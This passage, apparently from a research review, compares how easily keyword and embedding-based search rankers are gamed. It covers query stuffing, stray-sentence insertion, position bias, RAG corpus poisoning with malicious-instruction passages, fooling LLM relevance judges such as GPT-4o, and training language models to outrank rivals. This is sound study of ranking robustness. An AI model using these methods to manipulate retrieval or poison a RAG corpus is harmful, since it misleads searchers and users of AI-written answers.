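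Learned rankers can also have simpler biases. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite evidence that rankers built on language models favour text that language models wrote. Authors can exploit such a bias without attack software by having a chatbot rewrite their pages.

### An early test of learned rankers

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018), Goren, Kurland and colleagues studied how easily edits to documents disturb a learned ranking, and they believed theirs was the first such study. It came two years before the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues. The rankers they studied used 26 features, which were hand-designed measurements of a page and its match with the query.

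They define the robustness of a ranking function f, for two pages d₁ and d₂ of which d₁ ranks higher, as the length of the smallest change v in the lower page's features that puts it on top:

robustness = smallest ‖v‖ such that f(d₂ + v) > f(d₁)

Averaging over pairs of pages gives the robustness for a query. This worst case is awkward to use for comparing rankers, so they add a second notion, stability, which limits how far any given change can move a score. A function is stable at level K if, for every page d,

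|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ K × ‖v‖

A lower K means a more stable function. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, K is at most the length of the weight vector. Weights of 3 and 4 give a length of 5, so changing the features by a distance of 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the length is 1 and the same change moves the score by at most 0.1. Developers often use regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Goren and colleagues conclude that stronger regularisation makes rankings more robust.

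The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. The second set of weights just given is the first divided by five, so the gaps between pages' scores shrink by the same factor and both sets rank every collection of pages identically. Regularisation can make a ranking steadier only by changing the relative sizes of the weights, and experiments are needed to show whether it does so usefully.

They generalize the result on weighted sums to a conjecture about variance, which is how much a learned function would differ if its developers had trained it on a different sample of data. They propose that lower variance makes rankings more robust. A function with high variance has fit accidents of its training data, which create jumps in its scores. An author's small edit can then change a document's score sharply.

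Goren and colleagues tested this with pages from a contest in which students rewrote their pages to rank higher. The contest had 31 queries, eight rounds, and five or six students per query. The researchers ranked the pages again with two learned rankers and compared the order in each round with the order in the next. RankSVM computes a weighted sum, while LambdaMART adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which gives it higher variance. Between rounds, 26% of page pairs swapped places with RankSVM and 34% with LambdaMART. The top page changed 40% of the time with RankSVM and 60% with LambdaMART. RankSVM's rankings were still more stable after an adjustment for how much the students had edited, and they were at least as accurate. Within each method, weaker regularisation also went with less stable rankings.

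The comparison slightly favours RankSVM, because the students had been responding to a LambdaMART ranker and nobody had tried to beat RankSVM. Stability also isn't quite the same as resistance to gaming. A good engine should move a page up when its author improves it, but these measures count that as instability and would give a perfect score to an engine that never changed its rankings.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with BM25 and six neural rankers. BM25's rankings changed least and LambdaMART's most. This partly supports the conjecture, since BM25 learns almost nothing from data and so has almost no variance. But BERT's rankings were steadier than LambdaMART's even though BERT has far more parameters, so size alone doesn't predict instability. An early network called DSSM, which embeds queries and pages separately as a dense retriever does, had the third least stable top result.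 ColBERT, which uses BERT to compute a separate vector for every token, had a steadier top result than BERT itself. None of the six was a modern model that gives each page a single vector.

### What the defenders can reply

Defenders of embedding search can answer that it is harder for authors to adapt to a ranker that targets meaning. The proof by Raifer and colleagues assumes that editing takes almost no effort. This is reasonable if the author adds a keyword, but much less so if the author has to change what the page is about.

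*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) models authors who would rather not change their pages. Each author chooses a point in an embedding space, and the page closest to the query ranks first. An author's payoff is the chance of ranking first minus λ times the distance between the new page and the one the author originally wanted to publish. Suppose two authors start from the same page, and the distance is the square of the fraction of the way a page moves toward the query. If λ is 0.4, the only stable outcome is that both pages end up at the query. If λ is 4, the penalty for moving more than halfway is greater than the gain from ranking first, so each page keeps much of its original content.

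For any λ above 0.5, the competition never settles. At λ = 1, an author who moves a tenth of the way incurs a penalty of 0.01 and takes first place. The rival moves slightly further, and the two keep overtaking each other until the penalty for another step would equal the gain from winning. One of them then restores the original page, the other no longer needs to stay so far from its own original, and the cycle repeats. Madmon and colleagues prove that ranking rules that spread exposure more gradually among the pages can avoid this cycle.

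So the reply holds only if λ is higher for embeddings than for keywords, which the model leaves open. Keeping the embedding model secret presumably makes adapting harder. Some newer theory, such as *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), assumes that authors know the embedding model, which may be true only of published ones. Automatic text generation makes adapting easier, and *RLRF* (2025) trains language models to write competing pages using a ranker's feedback. The adversarial argument is an even bigger problem for the reply, because if a few odd tokens can move a page's embedding far in Madmon's space, its author has hardly any work to do.

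Defenders can also say that some adaptation is good for readers, as when the ibuprofen seller adds accurate paragraphs on side effects. Kurland and Tennenholtz accept that many edits are legitimate and needn't lower a page's quality. But Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) warn in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* that edits made for rank can worsen search results even when the edited pages are of high quality. In the two-author example, both dosage pages may be excellent, but the searcher who asks about side effects still finds nothing. So judging whether adaptation helps means looking at the whole set of results as well as each page.

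### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides expect different answers to four questions, all of which experiments can address.

1. Do the old tricks still work? Defenders expect an embedding to change little when an author repeats keywords or pastes the query into a page. Critics expect the pasted query to work, because a query's embedding is close to that of its own text.
2. Who gains when authors adapt? If equally motivated authors respond to a keyword ranker and to an embedding ranker, one of the two groups may climb further or do more damage to the results.
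3. What can machine-optimised text achieve? The adversarial argument shows that high-scoring nonsense probably exists. It doesn't show how cheaply an attacker can find it, or whether it works on a model the attacker has never seen.
4. Do laboratory results carry over to real engines? These may combine keyword scores and embeddings with rerankers, link data and spam filters, any of which could stop a trick that works on one component.

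## Whether repeating keywords and queries still works on embeddings

In experiments on embedding models so far, pasting the query once into an off-topic page usually does nothing, but pasting it three times often works. Once can be enough if the page already ranks well.

### The text closest to a query

Some systems rely on a query being close to text that repeats or rephrases it. *PAQ* (2021) describes a question-answering system that stores millions of questions with their answers, finds the stored question most similar to a new one, and returns its answer. For "when was the last time anyone was on the moon", a helpful match is "when was the last year astronauts landed on the moon". This works because every stored question has an answer, while a web page that repeats the question may not answer it.

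Developers weaken the effect by treating queries and passages differently. Karpukhin and colleagues used separate networks for questions and passages. Other models, such as the E5 family, use one network but put the label "query:" or "passage:" before each text so that the network can process them differently.

Training on irrelevant texts that BM25 ranks high also helps, because the network learns that shared words aren't enough to make a text relevant. However, developers rarely include texts with a pasted query among these examples.

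In *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted parts of each document in many combinations and measured how its score changed, to find the part that most determined its relevance. They then trained the retriever to score the original document highest, followed by a copy missing one sentence of that part, a copy missing the whole part, and an unrelated document. They also made copies with words swapped to raise the score, and trained the retriever to score these below the original. The retriever withstood attacks better than models with earlier defences.

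### What happened when researchers pasted queries into passages

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested simple insertions on ordinary models without such defences. They used 97 queries from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, which average 58 words. They inserted each query's text into five randomly chosen passages and checked whether each altered passage would rank first or in the top five if an attacker added it to the collection. With 485 attempts per setting, each success adds 0.2 percentage points to the success rate.

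In one variation, they inserted only the query's keywords, leaving out words like "the". In another, they replaced the random passage with an equally long list of random words.

Four of the five embedding models had been trained on retrieval data: the base and large versions of BGE, a supervised version of E5, and Snowflake's Arctic-embed. The table gives the range across those four in per cent, with first-place rates before the slash and top-five rates after it. All insertions are at the start of the passage.

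| Inserted text | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query in a random passage | 0–0.6 / 0–4.3 | 6.6–10.9 / 19.6–34.8 | 12.0–20.4 / 34.0–46.8 |
| Keywords in a random passage | 0–0.4 / 0.4–2.1 | 2.9–4.1 / 9.9–16.7 | 5.8–9.1 / 15.1–31.8 |
| Query in scrambled words | 0.4–3.5 / 5.6–18.6 | 19.2–29.1 / 46.0–62.7 | 22.7–43.5 / 53.4–74.6 |

Defenders of embedding search are right that inserting a query once does little. A six-word query makes up about 9% of a 64-word passage, and the rest evidently keeps the embedding where it was. After three insertions the query makes up about a quarter of the passage, and an off-topic text can then outrank 8.8 million others in more than one in ten attempts. These rates are for one planted passage, and a spammer can publish as many as they like.

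Scrambled passages with the query inserted did better than real ones. Tamber and Lin suggest that a text without a coherent topic leaves more room for the query to influence the score. A real passage on tax law would presumably pull the vector towards tax law, whereas a jumble of words would not pull it in any particular direction. Scrambled text is less useful to a spammer, because visitors would leave the page at once and a filter could easily spot it, so the figures for real passages are a better guide to the practical risk.

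The fifth model was an E5 trained only on web text, without human relevance labels. When the query was inserted once into a random passage, this model ranked the passage first in 6.8% of attempts and in the top five in 18.4%. The supervised E5 never ranked it in the top five. But with three insertions the supervised model did worse, ranking the passage first in 20.4% of attempts, against 14.6% for the unsupervised one. Training on relevance labels seems to have made E5 resistant to one mention of the query, but not to three.

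### Pages that already rank

Tamber and Lin took the passage that BGE-large ranked fifth for a query and put the query once at its start. This is more realistic than starting from a random passage, which people trying to rank for a query don't usually do. The passage moved to first place in 54.6% of attempts with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large, a reranker. The same insertion never moved a random passage to first place on BGE-large.

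Repeating the query in a page is more or less the old SEO advice to put the search phrase in the heading. It still works, and anyone can do it for free. It harms the searcher less than adding the query to a random passage would, because a page that already ranked fifth is probably on the right subject. Using the reader's question as a heading may even help the reader.

Inserting the query into a passage works much more often when the query is a claim. On SciFact, a collection of research abstracts whose queries are scientific claims, inserting the claim once into a random passage made BGE-large rank that passage first in 18.1% of attempts. The rate was the same on CLIMATE-FEVER, whose queries are claims about climate change, but only 1.2% to 3.5% on three collections with other kinds of queries. With scrambled passages, the rates on the two claim collections were 85.6% and 91.7%. Collection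 size can't explain the high rates, since SciFact has about 5,000 documents and CLIMATE-FEVER has 5.4 million. Tamber and Lin attribute them to the queries being claims. A pasted claim is already a statement, so it looks much more like a relevant passage than a pasted question does. People who search for a false claim to check it may therefore be unusually easy to mislead.

### Unrelated sentences in relevant passages

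Tamber and Lin also tried the opposite manipulation, adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage. For each query and model, they inserted a random sentence into the passage that the model had ranked first. An advertiser or propagandist could use this method to spread a message through someone else's good text.

The altered passage stayed in the top five in 33% to 66% of attempts with the sentence at the start and 54% to 84% with it at the end, depending on the embedding model. Adding a second sentence at the start lowered the rate to between 16% and 39%.

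Those top-five figures are less alarming than they look. MS MARCO passages average three or four sentences, and a passage with three useful sentences and one stray one still answers the question, so a good search engine might well leave it near the top. It is harder to justify ranking that copy first, above the original passage, which was still in the collection. This happened in 2.5% to 9.9% of attempts with the stray sentence at the start, and in 6.8% to 23.1% with it at the end.

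The attacker doesn't need to know which passage ranks first. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, write a relevant passage of about 100 words for each query, then put an unrelated sentence at its start. The resulting passage ranked first in 15% to 39% of attempts. This is evidence against the premise that answering a question takes less effort than imitating an answer.

The content of the sentence didn't matter much either. Potentially hateful sentences from the ToxiGen dataset did slightly better than random sentences of similar length on all five embedding models. These scores measure relevance, so there is no reason to expect hateful content to lower them, and it wouldn't lower a BM25 score either.

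Larger models weren't reliably safer. BGE-large was slightly better than BGE-base at resisting repeated queries in random passages, which ranked first 12.0% of the time after three insertions, against 17.5% for BGE-base. But it was much worse with an unrelated sentence at the start, which left the passage in the top five 56.3% of the time, against 34.2% for BGE-base. All five models Tamber and Lin tested are small by current standards, so their results don't show how today's embedding models with billions of parameters would do.

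### Rerankers and language-model judges

The four rerankers in the study were, if anything, easier to fool with a single insertion. Tamber and Lin compared each planted passage with the 100 passages that BM25 retrieved for the query. Adding one copy of the query to the start of a random passage put that passage first in 1.9% to 13.0% of attempts, and adding three copies did so in 15.7% to 29.3%. These figures assume that the passage gets past the retrieval stage.

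The two language models judged relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. GPT-4o never scored a random passage that began with the query above 1, however often the query appeared. Llama 3.1, Meta's smaller 8-billion-parameter model, gave such passages a score above 1 in at most 2.1% of attempts. A model that judges whether a passage answers the query is apparently hard to fool with the query alone.

An unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage got past GPT-4o easily, with a perfect 3 in 53.2% of attempts and at least a 2 in 97.9%. The instructions define a 2 as a passage that has some answer, possibly among extraneous information, which describes these passages fairly. A 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query, so the 53.2% is the better measure of failure. (Tamber and Lin also trained classifiers to detect insertions, with mixed results.)

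### The same insertions under BM25

None of this shows that embedding-based search is easier to game than keyword search. Tamber and Lin didn't report how the planted passages rank under BM25, which they used only to pick candidates for the rerankers.

The BM25 formula gives a rough idea of what the comparison would look like. Take the query "ibuprofen side effects", assume that its words are equally rare, and insert it into a random 58-word passage in a collection where 58 words is the average. With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the passage scores as follows, in rarity weights:

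| Copies of the query | BM25 score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 4.56 |

A genuine passage of average length that uses "ibuprofen" three times and the other two words twice each scores 4.32. That beats a planted passage with one or two insertions but loses to one with three. To beat three insertions, a genuine passage of that length would have to use each word three times, which takes up nine of its 58 words and scores 4.71. Some passages do that, and shorter ones can win with less repetition, but few passages would win either way. So BM25 follows the same pattern as the embedding models, and a passage with three insertions would probably rank first at least as often as the 12% to 20% that Tamber and Lin measured.

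BM25 differs from the embedding models in some other ways:

- It gives a scrambled passage exactly the same score as a coherent one of equal length, because it counts only the query's words.
- It ignores where in the passage the query appears.
- Keywords do almost as well as the full query, because words like "the" have very little weight.
- An unrelated sentence of 17 words lowers the contribution of each query word by 6% to 11%, through the length correction. The altered passage therefore can't outrank its original unless the new sentence happens to contain one of the query's words.

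BM25 thus has an advantage against unrelated sentences, which led the embedding models to rank the altered copy above the original in up to 23.1% of attempts. It has no obvious advantage against pasted queries and may do worse.

### A direct test on small collections

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same planted texts on BM25 and on BGE-small, an embedding model with 33 million parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model retrieved documents to work from. For each query, the researchers planted five short texts that contained the whole query, followed by a passage from a benchmark of malicious instructions. The 623 queries came from SciFact and NFCorpus, a collection on nutrition and health.

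They measured how often a planted text reached the top ten results and how much the quality of those results fell. They scored quality with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move nearer the top.

| Collection | Ranker | Planted text in top ten | Quality before | Quality after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 100% | 0.662 | 0.255 | 61% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 100% | 0.713 | 0.271 | 62% |
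| NFCorpus | BM25 | 87.6% | 0.308 | 0.181 | 41% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 98.8% | 0.345 | 0.205 | 41% |

The falls are nearly identical. BGE-small still ranked slightly better than BM25 after the attack, but only because it had started out better.

BM25 is probably less exposed on NFCorpus because the queries there are very short, averaging about 2.5 usable words. For a one-word query, a planted text that uses the word once can score at most about 1.69 times the word's rarity weight, while a real article of average length that uses it ten times scores 1.96 times that weight. Embedding search doesn't cap the score of a copied query in this way. When Sung and colleagues planted the bare query without the extra text, BGE-small's quality on NFCorpus fell further, to 0.137, and a planted text reached its top ten every time, while BM25's quality hardly changed. The extra text had diluted the query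 in the embedding, as the random passages did in Tamber and Lin's experiment.

This is the closest thing to the missing comparison, and it favours neither side. The attacker had easy conditions, with five texts per query, each repeating the query in full, in collections of only a few thousand documents. BGE-small is also a weak stand-in for a commercial embedding model. Still, if embeddings resisted keyword stuffing, they should have held up clearly better than keyword search here, and they didn't.

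### What dense retrievers reward besides meaning

Spammers can raise a passage's score without pasting in the query. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested for surface features that raise a score without making the passage a better answer. It used pairs of documents built from Wikipedia articles that differed in only one feature, with 250 questions for each feature. Dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the key sentence at the start, spelled a name exactly as the question did, or repeated the name. Asked when Seyhun was born, a retriever scored a text that used the name "Seyhun" above the same text with the name "Houshang Seyhoun".

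A later test combined these features. The bad document named the subject of the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned it again without giving the answer. The good document contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after it. Six dense retrievers scored the good document higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. A ColBERT model did so in 7.6% of cases, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever, in 8.0%.

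The test is uneven because eight of the good document's nine sentences are about something else. It doesn't include BM25, which would probably fail too. BM25 lowers the long document's score for its length and raises the other's for repeating the name, while the answer adds nothing because it isn't a query word. BM25 also shares three of the four biases that Fayyaz and colleagues found (toward short texts, exact spelling and repetition), which dense retrievers were supposed to avoid. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites a similar result on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, where neural retrievers ranked very short passages high although many of them contained no argument.

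When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the bad document, the retrievers ranked that document above the true evidence every time. GPT-4o models given the document answered less accurately than they did with no document, so the damage can reach people who read AI-written answers.

The fourth habit is a preference for early mentions, which BM25 lacks. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where in the passage the answer begins. On a scale of 100, the nDCG@10 of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 85 for answers in the first 100 characters to 71 for answers after the 500th, while BM25's rose from 77 to 79. Voyage's voyage-3-large fell only from 90 to 87, and rerankers stayed flat. The questions come from SQuAD, whose writers reused the passage's words, so BM25's scores are inflated, but the finding that they didn't fall still holds. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang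 and colleagues, 2026) found position effects across ten embedding models, and the effects grew with document length. Most of the models favoured early text, though NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 favoured late text.

An author can exploit this by putting text that matches the query at the top of a page and the content they want people to read further down. Tamber and Lin's results fit this pattern, since a query generally helped most at the start of a passage and an unrelated sentence did the least harm at the end. A search engine limits the effect if it splits long pages into short pieces and embeds each one separately.

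Builders can also train away much of this position bias. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on questions whose answers lay at the beginning, middle or end of documents. Each model came to favour the position where the answers in its training data were concentrated. With an even mix, the relative gap between a model's best and worst positions shrank by 56% to 87%. Common training collections such as MS MARCO have most of their answers near the start, so the bias seems to come largely from the data.

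*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight dense retrievers, including E5 and Qwen3-Embedding. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that named the answer the model's training made likely, even if the passage stated a different relation from the one in the question. If someone asks where a physicist was born, a passage saying that the physicist died in the likely city could get a boost. BM25 can't have this bias because it doesn't predict answers. A spammer could exploit the dense retrievers' bias by naming the obvious answer on a page about something else, and a page with a correct but surprising answer would be at a disadvantage.

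Some evidence points the other way. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) compared BM25 with nine dense retrievers on classical Arabic poetry. It added explanations to the queries and tested whether retrieval improved more when the new words overlapped with the poem or when they brought the query closer to it in meaning. Word overlap was the better predictor only for BM25. On one of the two collections, the more capable dense retrievers also depended less on word overlap (a correlation of −0.73 across the nine models). Exa's supporters would predict this, but the pattern didn't hold on the other collection, and nine models is a small sample.

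### Word counting inside neural rankers

Neural models may still behave somewhat like BM25 because counting words is a good way to find relevant text. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) took already trained dense retrievers and trained a small network to describe each token's internal vector as a short list of active features out of 32,768. Running BM25 on these features as if they were words matched or beat the retriever's own cosine score on both single-vector retrievers tested. Some features corresponded to particular words and others to broader concepts, so the models keep a good deal of word-level information even though nobody trained them to expose it.

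The clearest case is MiniLM, one of the four rerankers that Tamber and Lin attacked. Lu and colleagues found that it computes a semantic version of BM25. When they disabled the 13 components that match query words with document words, the average score of texts with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also showed that raising the rarity value the model stores for "computer" raises the score of a document containing only "computer computer computer".

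Repeating the query brings diminishing returns with MiniLM, much as it does with BM25. In Tamber and Lin's tests, a random passage ranked first in 13.0% of attempts with one copy of the query inserted, 21.9% with two and 24.7% with three. The rate for MonoT5-base rose more, from 7.6% to 23.1% to 29.3%. In one respect MiniLM is easier to stuff than BM25, because related words also raise its scores. For example, adding "Toronto" to a text can raise its score for a query about Quebec.

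Dense retrievers seem to match words in a less orderly way than rerankers. *MechIR* (2025) traced what happens inside both kinds of model when someone adds query words to a text. Several identifiable components in the reranker responded consistently, while the dense retriever's response was spread across many components, none of which reacted strongly. That makes it harder for a developer to find and switch off the part that rewards keyword stuffing. If a search engine retrieves by embeddings and then reorders the results with a model like MiniLM, word counting also affects the final order again.

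## Whether adapting authors gain more against keyword or embedding rankers

In the experiments on pasted queries, researchers manipulated the text only once, whereas real authors can keep editing a page as they see how it ranks. A group at the Technion studies this process through ranking competitions, in which students and programs write short documents for the same query and revise them over several rounds. Nachimovsky and colleagues used documents from these competitions to test keyword, embedding and language-model rankers against authors that edited with each of these methods. Authors generally gained most against rankers that scored text in a similar way to their own editing method, and no type of ranker resisted all of them.

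### How ranking competitions work

Each student gets a query and an example of a relevant document, and submits a plain-text document of at most 150 words. A hidden ranking function ranks the five documents for that query. The students then see the ranking, read all five documents and revise their own for the next round. High ranks earn a bonus on the course grade. Programs write some of the five documents, and others stay fixed throughout, but the students don't know this.

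Losing students tend to copy the winner, as the theory of Raifer and colleagues predicts. *Competitive Retrieval*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports that documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning became more like the winners in length, vocabulary and use of query words. This happened both when the ranker relied mostly on word counts and when it was a neural network. In some competitions the students could use chatbots, and 24 of the 44 prompts they shared contained a winning document from the previous round.

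Language models copy each other even more than students do. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) simulated 30-round competitions between instances of one language model, each with its own persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The documents in each ranking were more alike than those in an earlier competition between students. When Google's Gemma 2 wrote all five documents, only about half were still distinct by the end.

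Mordo and colleagues ran the same simulation with E5, BM25 and Contriever, an embedding model from Meta, and the documents converged at about the same rate under all three. Human raters gave the top documents written for BM25 and for E5 similar marks for quality and relevance. That counts against Bryk's forecast that publishers will write better when engines rank by meaning, although the simulated authors were small language models, not publishers. The simulation can't show which ranker makes it easier to move up the results, because all the authors in a game ran the same model and none had an advantage.

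### Each type of author against each type of ranker

Nachimovsky and colleagues used scaled rank promotion to measure how far documents climbed. It is the number of places a document moves divided by the most it could have moved in that direction. In a ranking of five, a document that rises from fourth to second moves two of a possible three places and scores 0.67. One that falls from second to third moves one of a possible three places and scores −0.33.

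The documents came from competitions on 15 queries. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes the first set, in which the ranker combined 25 measurements, nearly all of them based on words. The second set comes from Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, where the ranker was E5. Nachimovsky and colleagues had programs edit these documents and then ranked the results with six rankers of their own choosing. The programs were of three types:

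- The keyword author replaces one sentence with a sentence from a competitor's document. It looks for sentences that contain more of the query's words and resemble the top-ranked documents in vocabulary.
- The embedding author also replaces one sentence, but it chooses by the closeness of embeddings. One version uses Contriever and another uses E5.
- The language-model author gives the query, the document and some past rankings to a chatbot-style model, either Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, and asks for a version that will rank higher.

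The rankers were BM25, TF-IDF, Contriever, E5, and the same Llama and Gemma models, which judged each document's relevance. The table gives the average scaled rank promotion and leaves out TF-IDF, whose figures were almost the same as BM25's.

| Author | BM25 | Contriever | E5 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Keyword | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
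| Embedding (Contriever) | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Embedding (E5) | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Language model (Gemma) | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Language model (Llama) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Keyword tactics are much less effective against embedding rankers. The keyword author gained over 40% less against Contriever and E5 than against BM25, though it still gained about a quarter of the places available. The embedding authors made up most of that difference, gaining 0.36 and 0.33 against the ranker from their own model family. They gained 0.27 and 0.23 against BM25, so embedding tactics are also less effective against a keyword ranker.

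Which type of ranker is easier to game depends on which of the five author programs is used. The largest gain by any program was 0.43 against BM25, 0.36 against Contriever and 0.33 against E5, which makes BM25 the easiest to game. Averaged over all five programs, the gain was 0.25 against BM25, 0.29 against Contriever and 0.27 against E5, which makes BM25 slightly harder to game. The two language-model programs, whose method is the easiest for an ordinary site owner to use, both gained more against the embedding rankers than against BM25. Llama gained about three times as much against the embedding rankers.

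The students also gained more against the embedding rankers. However, the second set of documents came from competitions in which E5 ranked the entries, so many of the students had been writing for E5 and their edits may simply have suited it.

The largest gains in the table came when the same language model wrote and ranked the documents. An engine that reranks its results with a widely available chatbot may therefore be especially exposed to authors who use that chatbot. The ranking and writing models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the effect might be weaker in larger models.

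### How far to trust these figures

The programs had settings, such as how much weight to give the query's words, and Nachimovsky and colleagues chose the settings that gained most against each ranker. The figures are therefore close to a best case, in which the author already knows what works. The keyword and embedding authors each had 198 possible combinations of settings, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. The language-model authors had only four, so their figures probably understate what they can do. With only 15 queries, some of the apparent gain from picking the best of 198 combinations is luck, and the table has no significance tests.

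The embedding authors also used versions of Contriever and E5 that had not been trained on relevance labels, while their rankers used versions trained on MS MARCO. An author with a copy of the ranker might gain more than 0.36, which would narrow the gap with BM25.

Every document was short, and most were relevant before anyone edited them. When five documents all answer the query, small differences decide the order, and a document can climb two places without making the results worse for the searcher. On the web, a page first has to beat thousands of others to reach the top ten, which none of this evidence tests.

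Nachimovsky and colleagues measured harm in a separate experiment, using competitions on 30 other topics. They scored the top result on a 100-point scale, first with documents from students alone and then with documents from both students and language models. For queries written by people, the score fell from 92.6 to 90.1 under the keyword rankers and from 92.3 to 89.2 under the embedding rankers, which lost only 0.6 points more. The mixed pools presumably also held more documents, which gives any ranker more chances to put the wrong one first.

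A follow-up simulation seems at first to show that embedding rankers are easier to game. In 1,800 competitions, two embedding authors and two language-model authors edited their documents for four rounds while a fifth document never changed. If editing made no difference, the unchanged document would average third place. For human-written queries, its average position was 2.79 under the keyword rankers and 3.09 under the embedding rankers. For the three types of machine-written query, it also placed about 0.2 places worse under the embedding rankers.

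Half of the active authors in this simulation used embeddings to guide their edits and none used keywords, so the result is what one would expect if authors gain most against rankers of their own type. A fair version would add keyword authors and could easily give the opposite result.

### Opponents who respond

The main table also comes from an offline test, in which a program edits a stored document and the other authors can't react. Bardas and colleagues ran both an offline test and live competitions, so their results indicate how much the other authors' reactions matter. Their bots were GPT-4o prompts that included the query, the current document and some past rankings. They tried 192 prompts, and two of the best three were the same under E5 and LambdaMART, a ranker built on hand-designed measurements.

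In the offline test, the two bots scored 0.24 and 0.34 under E5, and 0.35 and 0.32 under LambdaMART, so neither ranker was clearly harder to game. The scores are less impressive than they look because Bardas and colleagues left out documents already in first place, which can only fall. With four documents per query, as in the E5 competitions, a bot whose document landed in a random position would therefore average 0.17.

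In the live competitions under E5, where students could respond, the bots scored only 0.10 and 0.05, while the students they faced scored 0.03 and −0.01. The bots still produced relevant documents more often, in 80% of cases against about 65% for students. Raters judged one bot's documents better than the students' and the other's worse. If live opponents generally shrink gains this much, the main table overstates the gains an author can keep. Bardas and colleagues held no live competition under BM25, so nobody knows whether gains under a keyword ranker would shrink as much.

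Authors can do much better than prompting. *RLRF* describes how to train a language model as an author without access to the ranker's scores or internals:

1. Several copies of the model compete for a query, each revising its document after every round.
2. The ranker puts their documents in order.
3. The researchers keep the top and bottom documents, along with the prompt.
4. They train the model to make documents like the top one more probable and documents like the bottom one less probable. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

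The best of the trained models started from a Mistral model that had done worst of four before training. It trained on rankings by E5 for 450 queries and then competed on 50 new ones. It came first in 60% of rounds against untrained authors built on other language models and in 75% against untrained copies of itself. Chance was 20%. Untrained rivals caught up somewhat over the 30 rounds by moving towards the same highly relevant documents.

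This seriously weakens the argument that adapting to embeddings takes more skill than adding keywords. Training a model to do it takes skill, but the only data needed is the rankings for a few hundred queries, which any author can observe. Once someone has trained the model, using it takes no more effort than using any other chatbot.

The trained authors also competed under rankers they had not trained against, and the results don't fit a simple rule that success depends on whether the test ranker matches the training ranker. The table gives the share of rounds each trained author won, with the best untrained rival's share in brackets.

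| Trained against | Tested under supervised E5 | Tested under the other unsupervised embedding model | Tested under BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised E5 | 27% (20%) | 28% (25%) | 29% (21%) |
| Contriever | 44% (17%) | 50% (15%) | 58% (12%) |

The author trained against E5 lost most of its advantage on every other ranker, even the supervised version of E5. The author trained against Contriever did best under BM25, a keyword ranker. This is probably because texts that Contriever ranks highly also tend to contain the query's words, but the experiment doesn't test this. It does show that training against an embedding ranker can be a good way to game keyword search. No author in this study was trained against BM25, so it is unknown whether the reverse holds.

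### Authors who want to rank for several queries

People word the same question in many ways, and an author wants to rank for all of them. In the competitions reported in *Competitive Retrieval*, 84 students wrote documents for 30 topics, each with three differently worded queries for the same information. A student's bonus depended on their document's median rank across the three queries. The competitions used two rankers, BERT and a version of LambdaMART with nine features.

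Under LambdaMART, at least 65% of the documents that won any of the three queries won all of them. Under BERT, fewer than 9% did, and nearly two thirds won only one. When a winning document lost one of its other queries, its average rank was between second and third under LambdaMART and between third and fourth under BERT. This gap is the largest advantage for a neural ranker in any of these competitions. It could plausibly discourage authors, who would have to write more pages to cover the same searches.

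This result may not carry over to the choice between BM25 and embeddings. The BERT model was a reranker that read the query and document together, whereas a dense retriever gives each document a single vector for all three queries. Similar queries should get similar vectors, so one document might well win all three.

LambdaMART also differs from BM25, which was only one of its nine measurements. Another was the BERT model's score. Four others, such as the document's length and the variety of its vocabulary, don't involve the query, so they give a document the same boost for all three queries. This makes it easier to win all three together.

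BERT's inconsistency makes it harder for authors to improve their rankings, but it also means that two people with the same question can see different results if they word it differently. The three queries for each topic asked for the same thing, and at least two of three raters judged more than 97% of the students' documents relevant. A ranker that compared meanings perfectly would have ranked the documents in nearly the same order each time, but BERT's order changed a lot with the wording. The difficulty didn't lead students to write better, since raters judged quality about the same under both rankers.

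### Whether embedding rankers favour text by language models

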